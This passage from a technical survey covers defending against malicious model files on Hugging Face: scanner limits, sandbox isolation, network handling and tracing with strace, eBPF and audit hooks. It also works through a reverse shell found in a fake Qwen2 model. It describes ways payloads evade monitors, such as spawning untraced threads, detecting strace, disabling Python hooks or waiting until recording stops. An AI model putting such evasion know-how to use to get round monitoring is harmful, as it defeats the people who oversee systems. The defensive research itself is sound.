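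Many of its failures had mundane causes, such as some YOLO models using a shorter name for a class than the library does. More fundamentally, an attacker might combine permitted calls to do something harmful. Kellas's team knew of no such attack, but their method does not rule one out.

### Data-only formats

A SafeTensors file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array. The rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers. The loader has nothing to import or call, and Trail of Bits has audited the format, according to Hugging Face.

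Everything else the model needs, including any code from the repository, is outside the SafeTensors file. There may also be pickle files next to it. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, so testing only the weights leaves that file unchecked.

Pickle seems to be less common in new models. Kellas's team found pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with similar download numbers. This does not show a fall across the whole hub, because the second figure excludes older repositories, which people still download in large numbers.

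Attackers have also used data-only files to carry malware. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a Windows remote access trojan, which gives an outsider control of the computer, to GGUF files. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the trojan.

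Loading such a file does not start a shell, because the user still has to run the printed command. A sandbox that only loads the model would therefore miss the attack. A static check could find the extra bytes by comparing the end of the last array with the end of the file.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face displays the results of several scans beside the files on its hub:

- An antivirus program, ClamAV, examines every file each time someone changes a repository (Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes the process). It used to miss pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops it, has added detection of threats specific to model files.
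- PickleScan lists the imports in pickle files and highlights suspicious ones.
- Guardian, a scanner from Protect AI, covers pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page about that company.
- JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file to see whether it is malicious. As Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page about JFrog explains, the aim is to reduce false positives, since code inside a model file is not always harmful.
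- Results from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security tools, have appeared on the hub since October 2025, when VirusTotal (2025) announced the partnership.

A separate scan looks for passwords and keys that people have uploaded by mistake. Hugging Face's documentation does not describe any check that loads each model and records the processes it starts.

According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the company's product may flag a model that Hugging Face does not mark as dangerous, and the reverse also happens. A missing result does not mean a file is safe, because the scan may be unfinished or may have failed. In the sample of popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, 685 of 9,544 pickle files had no valid result. Of the others, 5,840 were labelled safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. Users will probably learn to ignore a caution label that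 appears on a third of files.

### Must static scanning fail?

Ravia argues that static scanners cannot reliably analyse code stored in a model because static code analysis generalises the halting problem and is therefore "NP-hard". NP-hard usually describes problems that a computer can solve, but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Software often handles such problems in practice. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish, is harder. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however much computing time is available.

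Predicting whether code will start a shell is undecidable too. Suppose somebody had a perfect scanner for this, and consider the following function, in which calculate stands for any program that only does arithmetic:

```python
def layer(x):
    calculate()
    os.system("date")
    return x
```

The function starts a shell only if `calculate` finishes. A scanner that could always predict whether the shell will start could therefore also determine whether `calculate` finishes. Since this would work for any calculation, the scanner would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so a perfect scanner cannot exist.

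But a checker can still be useful if it rejects everything it cannot prove safe, including some files that are harmless. PyTorch's weights_only mode works this way, blocking functions outside an approved list without predicting what they would do. The halting problem does not rule out such a checker, although even a strict one can have bugs, as CVE-2025-32434 showed.

The argument is also weaker for an ordinary pickle file than for stored Python code. A pickle program has no loops, so a scanner can follow it from start to finish. The functions it calls and any Python code that comes with the model are harder to analyze. Ravia's better argument is practical: strict allowlists reject good models such as YOLO. The 219 repositories with files that weights_only would refuse support this argument, which does not depend on the theory of computation.

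Undecidability limits dynamic analysis too. A run in which no shell starts shows only one path through the code, and the code might take another path with different input, on another date or on a computer with a graphics processor. Ali and Case report that the malicious files ModelShield missed in one test had payloads that never ran or did nothing harmful during monitoring. A static scanner might still have caught the payloads that never ran.

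## Building the isolated environment and running the model

A sandboxed run gives useful evidence only if the model loads and any payload gets far enough to act. The defender therefore needs an environment that protects the host but otherwise resembles a real user's machine. The defender must choose an isolation boundary, decide what to put inside it, and get the model to load, which is often the hardest step.

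### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network. It starts quickly, uses little extra memory and barely slows the programs inside it. But because it shares the host's kernel, a payload can escape by exploiting a kernel bug, a careless setting or a flaw in the container software. *Security Model*, by the developers of the stricter sandbox gVisor, describes exploits of bugs that a program can reach through system calls as the most common kind. In Dirty Cow, for example, a program used several threads to trigger a timing error in the kernel and gained control of a page of the system's memory.

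The shared kernel also makes monitoring easier, because a monitor on the host can see every process in the container. A payload inside the container cannot easily switch that monitor off. Dyana, the security company Dreadnode's open-source sandbox for model files, combines an offline container with the monitoring program Tracee. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists Tracee as running beside the container rather than in it.

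gVisor puts another layer between the model and the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, does the work of a kernel for the processes in the sandbox. When a model opens a file or starts a program, the Sentry handles the request with its own code and never passes the call straight to the host. The Sentry itself may make only a small set of host calls. An attacker who takes over the Sentry is therefore still confined, and gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* notes that an escape usually requires a chain of several exploits.

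This protection reduces speed and compatibility somewhat. Northflank, a cloud hosting company, estimates that programs that read and write a lot of data run 10 to 30% slower, while calculations slow down less. Loading a model involves a lot of reading, so the slowdown will probably be noticeable. Some programs may also fail because the Sentry does not implement every system call. Switching to gVisor is fairly easy, though, because it follows the same standard as ordinary containers and works with Docker, a widely used container program.

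With gVisor, a monitor on the host misses most of the activity inside the sandbox. If a payload starts a shell, the Sentry handles the execve call, and the host's kernel never receives it. So the defender has to record events inside the sandbox or get them from the Sentry.

In a virtual machine, a payload that exploits a kernel bug controls only the simulated computer. To reach the host, it needs another flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or imitates its devices. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but the project's security page warns that code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that its helper programs on the host often have no sandbox. gVisor's developers have an interest in this comparison, but they are right that a virtual machine's strength depends on how much host code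 it exposes.

Virtual machines also need more memory and upkeep. Dangerzone, a tool for opening suspicious documents safely, tried them but returned to containers because supporting them on several operating systems took too much maintenance. MicroVMs are lighter virtual machines. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, gives each microVM its own kernel but simulates very few devices, which shortens start-up time and leaves less code to attack.

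A virtual machine normally looks like a single process from the host, whatever is running inside it. Most defenders therefore put the monitor inside the virtual machine, where it shares a kernel with the payload. Ali and Case do this, and their threat model excludes payloads that gain administrator rights and then tamper with the monitor.

A container inside a virtual machine is a good compromise. The monitor can run in the virtual machine but outside the container, where it can observe every process, and a payload that escapes the container reaches only a disposable machine. The monitor should not serve as the isolation boundary. Some tools pause each system call and then allow or block it, but allowed calls still reach the kernel. In a multithreaded program, one thread may also change a call's arguments after the tool has checked them.

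### Access to a graphics processor

Giving the sandbox access to a graphics processor weakens its isolation. The model can then reach the host's graphics driver, and a container also needs extra software to set up the connection, usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit for NVIDIA processors.

In July 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit runs small programs called hooks while it prepares a container, and NVIDIA's advisory warned that an attacker could use some of them to run code with elevated permissions. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could gain full control of the host. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902 · Nvidia+4 · Nvidia Container Toolkit+4* (2025) lists version 1.17.8 as the fix.

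The attack required more than a model file. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* describes an attacker who supplied the container image, the template from which a container starts, along with a malicious library. In a model sandbox, the defender normally builds the image. The flaw would be dangerous if the defender ran an image that came with the model, or saved a container that a payload had altered and started the next run from it.

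Many checks do not need a graphics processor. Digregorio and colleagues measured RE-MOAT's speed with the frameworks running only on the main processor. In PyTorch, the argument `map_location="cpu"` makes `torch.load` keep the weights in main memory, even if they were saved from a graphics processor.

### What to put in the sandbox

The command below starts a restricted Docker container for one model. It uses an image named model-sandbox, which the defender has already built with the necessary framework and a short loading script.

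```bash
docker run --rm --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --user 1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --cpus 2 --memory 16g --pids-limit 256 \
  -v /srv/model:/model:ro \
  model-sandbox python load.py /model
```

The first line disables the network and deletes the container afterwards. The second makes the container's files read-only, except for a temporary folder in memory, and runs the script as an ordinary user. The third removes special privileges and prevents the script from gaining new ones. The fourth limits processor use, memory and the number of processes, and the fifth mounts the model read-only. RamaLama, a tool for running language models in containers, also mounts the model read-only and disables the network (Red Hat Developer, 2025). By default it uses rootless containers, which run without administrator rights on the host.

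Some of these restrictions can interfere with a payload. Docker does not let programs run directly from the temporary folder created here, so a payload that saves a program there and tries to start it will fail. A system call trace still shows the attempt, but a monitor that records only successful starts would miss it.

The sandbox should contain no real passwords, keys or tokens. On a cloud machine, programs can often request access tokens from an internal network address, even after the key files are deleted. In one of the traces that Nambiar and colleagues published, a payload looks up a website through 169.254.169.254. On Google Cloud, this address also issues access tokens if the machine has a service account. The defender should remove that account or block token requests.

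The tools around the model may need credentials too. DynaHug's instructions describe one program that can download models, analyse them and upload the results to cloud storage, all in the same container. A payload in a model could reach whatever credentials the upload uses. Collecting the trace with a separate process outside the container is safer.

Fake credentials can help reveal theft. Many of Ali and Case's rules for detecting theft match only if the payload reads a sensitive file and then sends something over the network. If the file does not exist, the payload may give up after trying to open it. Putting a worthless key in the usual folder lets the payload read the file and go on to the network step.

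Limits on processor time, memory and child processes stop a payload from overloading the machine, for example by endlessly starting copies of itself. ModelShield runs each model in a separate process with such limits and stops the analysis after 300 seconds. The parent process keeps collecting events in case the model crashes. A defender has to choose limits with the framework in mind, since Docker's process limit also counts threads and PyTorch may start many. If a run hits a limit, the result should be "incomplete" rather than "clean".

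Each run needs a fresh copy of the environment. One attack that Digregorio and colleagues tested creates a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library. If the next model ran in the same environment, it would import that file, and the defender might blame a harmless model for the attack. Replacing a container is quick, but restoring a virtual machine takes longer. ModelShield takes an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so a ten-second reset would increase that time by more than half. Ali and Case do not describe a reset between models.

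### Closed, simulated and logged networks

Cutting network access is the safest choice, and Dyana does it by default, but a payload that needs a connection may then stop early. For example, Nambiar and colleagues describe a model, gpt2-rs, whose payload downloads Python code from the text-sharing site Pastebin and runs it. Without a network, the trace would show the failed attempt to reach Pastebin but not what the code would have done. The attempt is still useful evidence. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a model loaded from a local file can be considered suspicious if it connects to a remote server.

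When the network is cut, whether a reverse shell appears depends on whether the payload starts the shell before or after trying to connect. The fake Qwen2 file started bash first, and bash then tried to connect. In Ali and Case's trace, bash wrote two short error messages after the attempt, so the connection probably failed, but the trace had already captured the shell. In the standard reverse-shell pattern in ModelShield, the payload connects to the attacker's computer and then starts the shell. Without a network, such a payload would normally stop at the failed connection, and a detector that looked only for shells would miss it.

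A simulated network can get the payload past this point. Nambiar's team set up a small server on the same machine to answer their test payloads, which opened reverse shells to a local address. The server accepted the connection and sent the command "exit", so the shell started and then closed. Ali and Case also used a local address in place of the attacker's server in some tests. Both groups already knew which addresses the payloads would contact. A defender testing an unknown model has to redirect all traffic to the simulated server, which cannot supply the attacker's real code. Encrypted connections may also fail because the server lacks the right certificate.

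The third option, allowing real connections and logging them, reveals the most and carries the most risk. ModelShield flagged a repository that imitated a small add-on for an image model. During loading, the repository's code started a shell, collected details about the computer, including its environment variables, and sent them to four internet addresses. A closed network would have hidden the last step. But the attacker presumably received the details of the test machine, and other payloads might use an open connection to attack someone else. The sandbox must not have access to the defender's internal network, since a payload could attack a vulnerable service there without escaping the sandbox.

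A sensible approach is to start with network access blocked. If the model tries to connect, the defender can repeat the run with a simulated network and, if necessary, with a logged connection from a disposable virtual machine. The defender should download the whole repository beforehand so that ordinary requests for missing files don't look like attacks. The defender should still check requests to Hugging Face, since an attacker can host code there too.

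### Getting the model to load

The defender must first identify the model's file format, because the wrong loading function may reject the file before the payload runs. When Ali and Case tried DynaHug on 41 malicious models, torch.load failed on all 32 that were not PyTorch files before their payloads could run.

A file's extension is often not enough. A .bin file, for example, may hold a bare pickle program, a zip archive containing one, or a model in TorchScript, another PyTorch format. ModelShield resolves this in steps:

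1. It reads the configuration files, which may name the framework and the type of model.
2. It compares the file's extension with a list of 36 supported formats.
3. If several formats are possible, it examines the first bytes of the file, which usually identify the format.
4. If the model consists of several files, such as a description of the architecture and separate weights, it works out the order in which to load them.

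Before loading anything, it also checks for warning signs such as a file smaller than one kilobyte, an embedded program, or a file that fits two formats at once.

The loading script then calls the same function a user would, such as torch.load for a single PyTorch file, joblib.load for a scikit-learn model or from_pretrained for a Transformers repository. Loading shortcuts can defeat the purpose of the test. For example, Dreadnode's *Loaders* describes a low-memory mode in Dyana that sets up a model without loading its weights. That mode would probably miss a payload in the weights file.

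Missing libraries are a common cause of failure. If a model needs a package that the sandbox lacks, Python raises an error, and the payload may never run. ModelShield missed five malicious files in one test for this reason and detected all five once Ali and Case had installed the packages. It missed four more because their payloads were written for Windows. Nambiar's team built 20 payloads that would run only on a computer with certain little-known Python packages installed.

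The defender should therefore install the packages that the repository requires. Installation can run code from those packages, so it should take place inside the sandbox and be monitored. Digregorio and colleagues suggest detecting missing packages and installing them automatically in isolated environments, but RE-MOAT does not yet do this.

The library versions in the sandbox also affect which attacks will work. ModelShield's main environment has PyTorch 2.4.0, which is vulnerable to some attacks that current versions block. But its copies of Transformers are older than 4.56.0, the first version vulnerable to the attack that Pluto Security described.

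RE-MOAT switches off PyTorch's weights_only mode and Keras's safe mode during analysis because, when these protections work, they stop loading before the payload acts. The defender then learns only that the framework rejected the file, which also happens with many harmless models. Digregorio and colleagues point out that users may switch the protections off to load such models, so they test what would happen in that case. The result can be stricter than some users need, since a flagged file might do nothing on a computer with the protections on, so it may be worth repeating the test with the user's own settings. An untrusted file should run without these protections only inside the sandbox.

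### Generating an input

Loading the model is enough to trigger payloads that run during deserialization. To test inference, the defender also has to give the model an input of the right type and size. A language model takes a sequence of numbers that stand for pieces of text, while an image model takes an array of pixels. If the input has the wrong type or size, the model may stop with an error before the payload runs.

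ModelShield looks for this information in the model's configuration, which may give the image size or the number of entries in the vocabulary. If these details are missing, it uses typical values for the framework, then looks for clues in folder names, such as "bert" for a text model or "whisper" for speech. It then generates matching random data, which is usually enough to run the model but not to trigger a payload that runs only on a particular input.

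Ali and Case assigned 19 of their 41 malicious models to the execution phase rather than loading. This suggests that a test of loading alone would miss many attacks, but 19 is probably too high because it includes the fake Qwen2 file, whose shell started during loading. In some of the other cases, loading returned a function, and the payload ran only when something called it.

### Three set-ups compared

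The three systems from 2026 make different compromises between isolation, realism and the number of files they can handle.

| | DynaHug | ModelShield | RE-MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Docker container inside a Google Cloud virtual machine | Three virtual machines on one workstation | Container |
| Software | One image with Python 3.10 | Five prebuilt environments with Python 3.9 | Main framework libraries; ten extra packages for one test |
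| Files | Mainly pytorch_model.bin | 36 formats | PyTorch and Keras files in the hub test |
| Size limit | Based on estimated memory use | 5 GB per file | 16 GiB per file |
| Phases | Loading | Loading and inference | Loading in the hub test; inference too in attack tests |
| Reported coverage | None comparable | Environments for 99.8% of scanned models | 77,974 of 88,789 files |

DynaHug runs models in a Docker container inside a cloud machine, so a payload that escaped the container would still be inside that machine. Nambiar and colleagues chose Docker partly because system call traces vary with software and hardware, and their classifier needs comparable traces. However, the Docker command in DynaHug's instructions sets no limits on the network, memory or processes, and the tracing tool runs in the same container as the model. The design suits an experiment better than a service that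 accepts files from unknown users.

ModelShield handles the widest range of models. Ali and Case built five environments: two for PyTorch (one current and one older) and one each for TensorFlow with Keras, classical machine learning and ONNX. They rejected a separate environment for every model because it would take too much time and storage, and because many models do not list the packages they need. The five environments cover the frameworks of 99.8% of the models they scanned, 93.0% of which used PyTorch. Some of these models may still have failed to load correctly, because a PyTorch model can need a package that neither PyTorch environment contains, as the five missed files did.

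RE-MOAT's figure is closer to a measure of successful analysis. Digregorio and colleagues collected 88,789 files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories and tried to load them with only the main framework libraries. They excluded the files that needed other packages, which left 77,974, or about 88%. They did not count the other 10,815 as harmless, because an error could have stopped them before they did anything. A scanner in everyday use should report such files as "not analysed", so that nobody mistakes a failed load for a clean result.

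## Recording processes and tracing them to the model

When a model loads in the sandbox, the defender needs a record of every program that starts, with enough detail to connect a shell to the model file. Standard Linux tools can record the shell fairly easily, but connecting it to the model is harder because the framework makes so many system calls of its own.

### How Linux starts a program

Linux normally starts a program in two steps, and a monitor has to record both.

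First, a process creates a child with fork, vfork or clone. Fork gives the child a copy of the parent's memory. Vfork lets the child use the parent's memory until the child starts another program, which is faster than copying it. Clone lets the caller choose more precisely what the two processes share, such as memory or open files, according to the manual page hosted by Harvard's CS50 course. At this stage the child is still running its parent's program, so the child of a Python process is another Python process.

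Second, the child calls execve, which changes its program but not its process ID. The manual page *EXECVE(2)* calls it "highly misleading" to describe this as executing a new process. A monitor can therefore use the ID to link the clone record to the execve record, as with 4102 in the trace of the echo file.

For each program start, including failed attempts, the monitor should record the parent and child process IDs, the program's path and arguments, and the time. The time matters because Linux reuses process IDs.

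Checking the list of running processes every second can miss a shell that runs one short command, because it may finish within milliseconds. Linux also gives a child process a new parent if the original parent exits first, so a monitor that looks up the parent later may identify the wrong process.

Some of the recorded details can mislead an analyst:

- **The program's name.** By convention, the first argument repeats the name of the program, but the caller can put any text there. The path is more reliable.
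- **Scripts.** A text file can name an interpreter, such as /bin/sh, in its first line. If a payload runs such a file, the execve record contains the path of the script, although the kernel actually starts the shell. The monitor has to check which program the process is running afterwards.
- **Inherited connections.** Open files and network connections normally stay open when execve replaces a program. In a typical reverse shell, the payload makes its connection to the attacker's computer the standard input and output of the process before it starts the shell. The execve record looks the same as for a harmless shell, and the evidence of remote control is in the calls before it.

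### Tracing inside Python

Python has a built-in function, sys.settrace, that reports each Python function as it runs. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, switched it on just before loading a model and off just after. Unlike a list of system calls, the resulting trace shows an analyst which functions led to a suspicious action.

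Many libraries that load models contain native code, which is compiled from languages such as C and does not appear in a Python trace. The function os.system is itself written in C. Casey and colleagues therefore also recorded system calls with strace, a standard Linux tool, and combined these with the Python trace.

In nine of the malicious files they found, the Linux payload started a new thread to open a reverse shell. A tracer set with sys.settrace would miss this activity unless the defender had also set it up for new threads, because sys.settrace applies only to the thread that calls it. The socket and connect system calls revealed these files, but execve did not, probably because the connection failed before the payload could start its shell.

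Tracing with `sys.settrace` also slows Python down considerably, because Python calls the tracing function on every Python function call and usually on every line. The payload runs in the same Python process, so it can check whether tracing is on and switch it off.

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed a newer method, audit hooks, to make Python's actions visible to security tools. They have been available since Python 3.8. A hook is a function that Python calls before sensitive actions, such as importing a module, looking up a function for a pickle program or running os.system. For the pickle file that prints "hello", a hook would receive the request for posix.system and the text of the command. A hook slows the program less than sys.settrace because Python calls it only at these points.

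Hooks miss system calls that native code makes without notifying Python, and they don't record what a shell does after it starts. A copy of Python's documentation at remotebranch.eu also warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. A security tool should at least add its hooks through Python's C interface before Python starts, and remove or closely monitor any module that can change memory directly.

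The organisers of a hacking competition built a challenge that used Python's audit hooks as a sandbox, and participants then reported several supposed security flaws to Python's developers. One developer, Victor Stinner (vstinner, 2021), replied that the design explicitly excludes this use. Hooks are still useful as a second source of information alongside a trace of system calls. If a payload disables the hooks and starts a shell, the shell will still appear in the trace.

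### Strace and ptrace

Strace relies on ptrace, a system call that lets one process observe and control another. The Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page describes how a tracer follows each call:

1. The traced process makes a system call, and the kernel pauses the process before carrying out the call.
2. The tracer reads the arguments, including any text in the process's memory, and lets the process continue.
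3. The kernel carries out the call and pauses the process again.
4. The tracer reads the result and lets the process continue.

Ptrace attaches to individual threads, not whole processes, so a tracer has to follow every new thread and child. The kernel can attach it to them automatically. A defender who writes a tracer must turn this on separately for fork, vfork and clone, because the kernel reports some clone calls as one of the other two. Strace does all this with a single option, -f:

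```bash
strace -f -tt -s 4096 -e trace=%process,%network \
  -o trace.txt python load.py /model
```

Without -f, the trace would show Python creating a child process but nothing the child did, so the shell would be missing. The -tt option adds the time to each line, and -s sets the maximum length of each string strace prints. According to the Linux manual's *strace(1)* page, the default is 32 bytes, which would cut off most shell commands. Even 4,096 bytes may not be enough, since a single argument can be as long as 128 kilobytes on most computers.

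The -e option limits the trace to calls that concern processes or the network. This leaves out much harmless output, such as the files Python opens when it loads shared libraries. It also leaves out any theft or change of files, so a defender looking for more than shells needs a fuller trace.

The main disadvantage of strace is its speed. *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (pchaigno, 2019) explains that the computer has to switch to strace and back twice for each system call, even if strace ignores the call. The --seccomp-bpf option avoids most of these switches by putting a small filter in the kernel, which pauses the process only for the calls the user wants to see. When pchaigno, a strace contributor, used the option to record network connections while compiling the Linux kernel, the build took about half as long as with ordinary strace.

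This option suits a detector that looks for shells, because a model makes many calls to read data but should start very few programs. However, it works only if strace starts the program itself, which usually means running strace in the same container as the payload. It can also miss a call that another filter has already blocked, and Docker applies such a filter by default.

The overhead of ptrace is acceptable for a scanner. RE-MOAT uses ptrace through the debugging library libdebug. Digregorio and colleagues found that tracing on a laptop added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds, depending on the framework and phase. During loading, the delay grew roughly in proportion to model size, because a larger file takes more calls to read. Size made little difference during inference, since multiplying matrices requires no system calls. They recommend a faster method for monitoring models in everyday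 use.

A payload can detect that strace is tracing it. For example, strace is normally the parent of the program it starts, and the program can look up its parent. The -D option hides this particular sign. Tracing also changes how some programs behave. Programs such as sudo, which normally run with administrator rights, do not receive them under strace.

A payload can also escape tracing by creating a child process that strace does not trace, which the Linux manual lists as a known bug. If the payload runs as the same user as strace, it can also try to stop strace. The --kill-on-exit option limits the damage by ending the traced processes when strace exits. It is worth using anyway, because a payload's child processes may otherwise keep running after a time limit ends the trace.

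### eBPF

With eBPF, a defender can run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start or end of an execve call. The overhead is low because the calling process does not have to wait for a separate tracer. ModelShield uses eBPF to record eight groups of system calls, including those that create processes, start programs, open files and use the network.

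The kernel checks each eBPF program before accepting it and strictly limits its length and memory use. ModelShield therefore does as little as possible in the kernel. Its eBPF program discards calls from unrelated processes and packs each remaining call into a small, fixed-size record. An ordinary program outside the kernel interprets the records later.

Some information would be lost by then, so the eBPF program has to save it immediately. A call to read a file, for example, contains only a number that stands for the open file, so ModelShield keeps a table that links these numbers to file names. A call to open a network connection contains only the memory location of the address, so ModelShield copies the address while it is still there.

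The records stay in a buffer until the outside program collects them. If a model makes thousands of calls in a short burst, the buffer can overflow and lose records. ModelShield reduces this risk by emptying the buffer continuously while the model runs.

Ali and Case describe eBPF programs, unlike ptrace, as invisible to the process they monitor. This seems right for a payload with ordinary rights, but one that gained administrator rights could find and remove the programs. ModelShield also has a part that runs inside Python, which a payload could notice or change. Changing it would damage the labels on the records, but the eBPF program would still record the calls.

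Two other kernel methods are less suitable. Seccomp, which strace's filter uses, can block system calls, but it cannot read arguments passed as memory locations, such as the path in an execve call. It can therefore block all new programs but cannot single out shells. Kernel modules, which add code to the kernel, can control access to files and programs, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that they usually require administrator rights and system-wide settings. General security tools such as Falco and Sysdig use eBPF or kernel modules and could record a shell, but they do not mark when a model starts or finishes loading.

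| Method | What it records | What it misses | Cost | Can a payload notice or disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sys.settrace | Python functions | Native code, new threads unless set up separately, other programs | High | Yes, both |
| Audit hooks | Selected Python actions and their arguments | Native code that does not notify Python, other programs | Low | Yes, easily if the hook was added from Python |
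| strace (ptrace) | System calls, arguments and results; children with -f | Python functions, children created in a way that avoids tracing | Two pauses per call, fewer with a filter | It can notice strace and sometimes escape |
| eBPF | System calls of chosen processes | Python functions, records lost if the buffer overflows | Low | Not normally without administrator rights |

Either strace or eBPF can provide the main record of processes. Strace is easier to set up, while eBPF is faster and harder to evade. An audit hook takes little effort to add and can show which Python function a payload called, but a hook that records nothing is not evidence that a model is safe.

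### Why attribution is difficult

A payload's system calls look the same to the kernel as the thousands that the framework may make during a single load.

Casey and colleagues met this problem when they searched the traces of 12,973 models for a few suspicious operations. Their tracer flagged 86 models, but only 14 were malicious. The other 72 had opened a network socket, attached it to the computer's own internal address and closed it, probably to test whether the network was working.

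Digregorio and colleagues found the cause of a similar false positive when they ran the same tracer on a language model that contained no payload. The model used a Hugging Face library that relied on another package, which opened a socket when Python imported it. The import happened during loading, so the tracer attributed the socket to the model. RE-MOAT did not flag this model because it had imported the package before it started recording.

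### RE-MOAT's start and stop signals

RE-MOAT separates the model from its framework mainly by timing. The script that loads the model first completes as much of the framework's start-up as possible. It imports the libraries, checks for a graphics processor and triggers any set-up that a library would otherwise postpone until its first use. Only then does it load the model, between two signals. A signal is a short notification that the kernel delivers to a process. In outline, the script looks like this:

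```python
import os, signal, torch

finish_startup()                        # device checks and other set-up
os.kill(os.getpid(), signal.SIGUSR1)    # start recording
model = torch.load("model.pt")
os.kill(os.getpid(), signal.SIGUSR2)    # stop recording
```

Despite its name, os.kill only sends a signal, in this case SIGUSR1 to the script's own process. SIGUSR1 would normally end a Python process. Here the tracer intercepts it, because ptrace pauses a process whenever a signal arrives and lets the tracer discard the signal. RE-MOAT starts recording system calls at the first signal and stops at the second.

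Finding all the postponed set-up is the difficult part. Digregorio and colleagues did it by running harmless models and investigating each unexpected action by hand. They estimate that RE-MOAT needs about 20 extra start-up steps for the frameworks it supports. These steps take between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds per run. A model that needs an unfamiliar library can trigger more postponed set-up, so the researchers had to extend the script when they installed ten more packages for one test.

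RE-MOAT deliberately attributes everything between the two signals to the model, whether the call came from the framework's code or from code in the model file. An attacker can misuse the framework's own functions, so a shell that starts during loading is a concern whichever code started it.

The method has two weaknesses. A payload can wait in the background until recording has stopped. It could also presumably imitate the signals, since they come from the same process that runs it. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that RE-MOAT can withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

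### ModelShield's identifiers

ModelShield labels each system call with the model operation that led to it. This lets it follow work that the framework passes to other threads and processes:

1. **Wrap the loading function.** When Python imports a framework, ModelShield replaces functions such as torch.load with versions that do the same work but notify ModelShield first.
2. **Create an identifier.** When the script calls torch.load, the wrapper creates an identifier for this call. It stores the identifier and the current phase, loading or execution, in a table that the eBPF program can read. The entry belongs to the thread that called torch.load.
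3. **Label the system calls.** Whenever a thread makes a system call, the eBPF program looks up that thread in the table and adds the identifier and phase to the record.
4. **Pass the identifier on.** When a thread creates another thread or a child process, the eBPF program copies the entry to the new one. Since execve does not change the ID of a process, the entry remains valid when a child becomes a shell.
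5. **Update reused threads.** Frameworks often keep a pool of threads and give them one task after another. No clone call occurs when an existing thread receives a new task, so ModelShield updates the thread's entry just before the task begins. Otherwise the thread might keep the identifier of an earlier task.
6. **Repair missing labels.** A new process may make its first system calls before the eBPF program has copied the entry. ModelShield fills these gaps afterwards. It looks first in its list of tasks for pooled threads, then at the parent process, then in a table kept inside Python. If all of these fail, it assigns the call to the model that it is currently analysing.

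After loading finishes, ModelShield also wraps the model's functions, such as the one that generates text, so it can label calls during inference in the same way.

The last repair step prevents a missing label from hiding a payload's actions, but it may attribute something the framework did to the model. The labels are also imprecise, because everything the thread does during torch.load receives the same identifier, including the framework's own file reads and any set-up it has postponed until then. The identifier therefore shows that a call happened during this load, but not that the attacker's code made it. ModelShield relies on its rules for suspicious behaviour to separate the attacker's calls from the framework's.

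The two methods could work well together. Completing start-up before recording, as RE-MOAT does, would remove much of the framework's activity from ModelShield's labelled calls. ModelShield's labels would help RE-MOAT deal with background threads, which may still be doing unrelated work when recording begins.

A defender with neither system can partly separate the model's actions from the framework's by loading a harmless model of the same type in an identical sandbox and comparing the traces. Actions that appear in both traces probably come from the framework. If a shell appears only in the untrusted model's trace, the most likely cause is the model file or the code that came with it.

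### The reverse shell of March 2026

The fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face shows how these records fit together. Their trace covers one load and four processes. In simplified form, with the command and the attacker's address left out, it looks like this:

```
132227  python3.9    opens the model file, unpacks it, clone
  132228  (sh)       loads the standard C library, clone
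    132229  sh→bash  execve("/usr/bin/bash"), clone
      132230  bash   socket, connect, two error messages
```

The load began in process 132227, when the script called from_pretrained. ModelShield gave this call the identifier bd999e7d and the phase "loading". Python opened the model file, recognised it as a tar archive and unpacked it into a temporary folder.

During this step, the process also read /etc/passwd, which lists the computer's user accounts. Attackers often read this file to learn about a machine, but here a standard library was looking up user names. An analyst who stopped at this event would have correctly judged the model malicious, but on the basis of a harmless file read.

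Python then read the unpacked pickle program. The last read, of 110 bytes, contained the REDUCE instruction that called os.system. A clone call followed and created process 132228.

The new process looked for the system's list of shared libraries and opened the standard C library, as a newly started program does. It was almost certainly /bin/sh, since os.system always starts that shell. The published trace does not include the execve call that would confirm this, because the only execve it lists for the whole chain is in the next process.

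That process, 132229, began as a copy of sh and became bash. ModelShield matched this to one of its patterns for starting a shell. Bash then created process 132230, which opened a socket and tried to connect to a computer on the internet. This matched a second pattern, for remote control. The trace ends with two error messages from the process.

The description of ModelShield suggests that a child process should inherit its parent's identifier, but in this trace the identifier changes to 017cca6f before the first clone call and to a8ecdbfc after it. The phase also changes from "loading" to "execution" before from_pretrained has returned, which probably explains why Ali and Case counted the model among those that acted during execution. Because the identifier changes, tracing the processes back to the model depends on the record of which process created which. Process 132230 was a child of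 132229, which was a child of 132228, which was a child of the Python process that had just read the pickle program.

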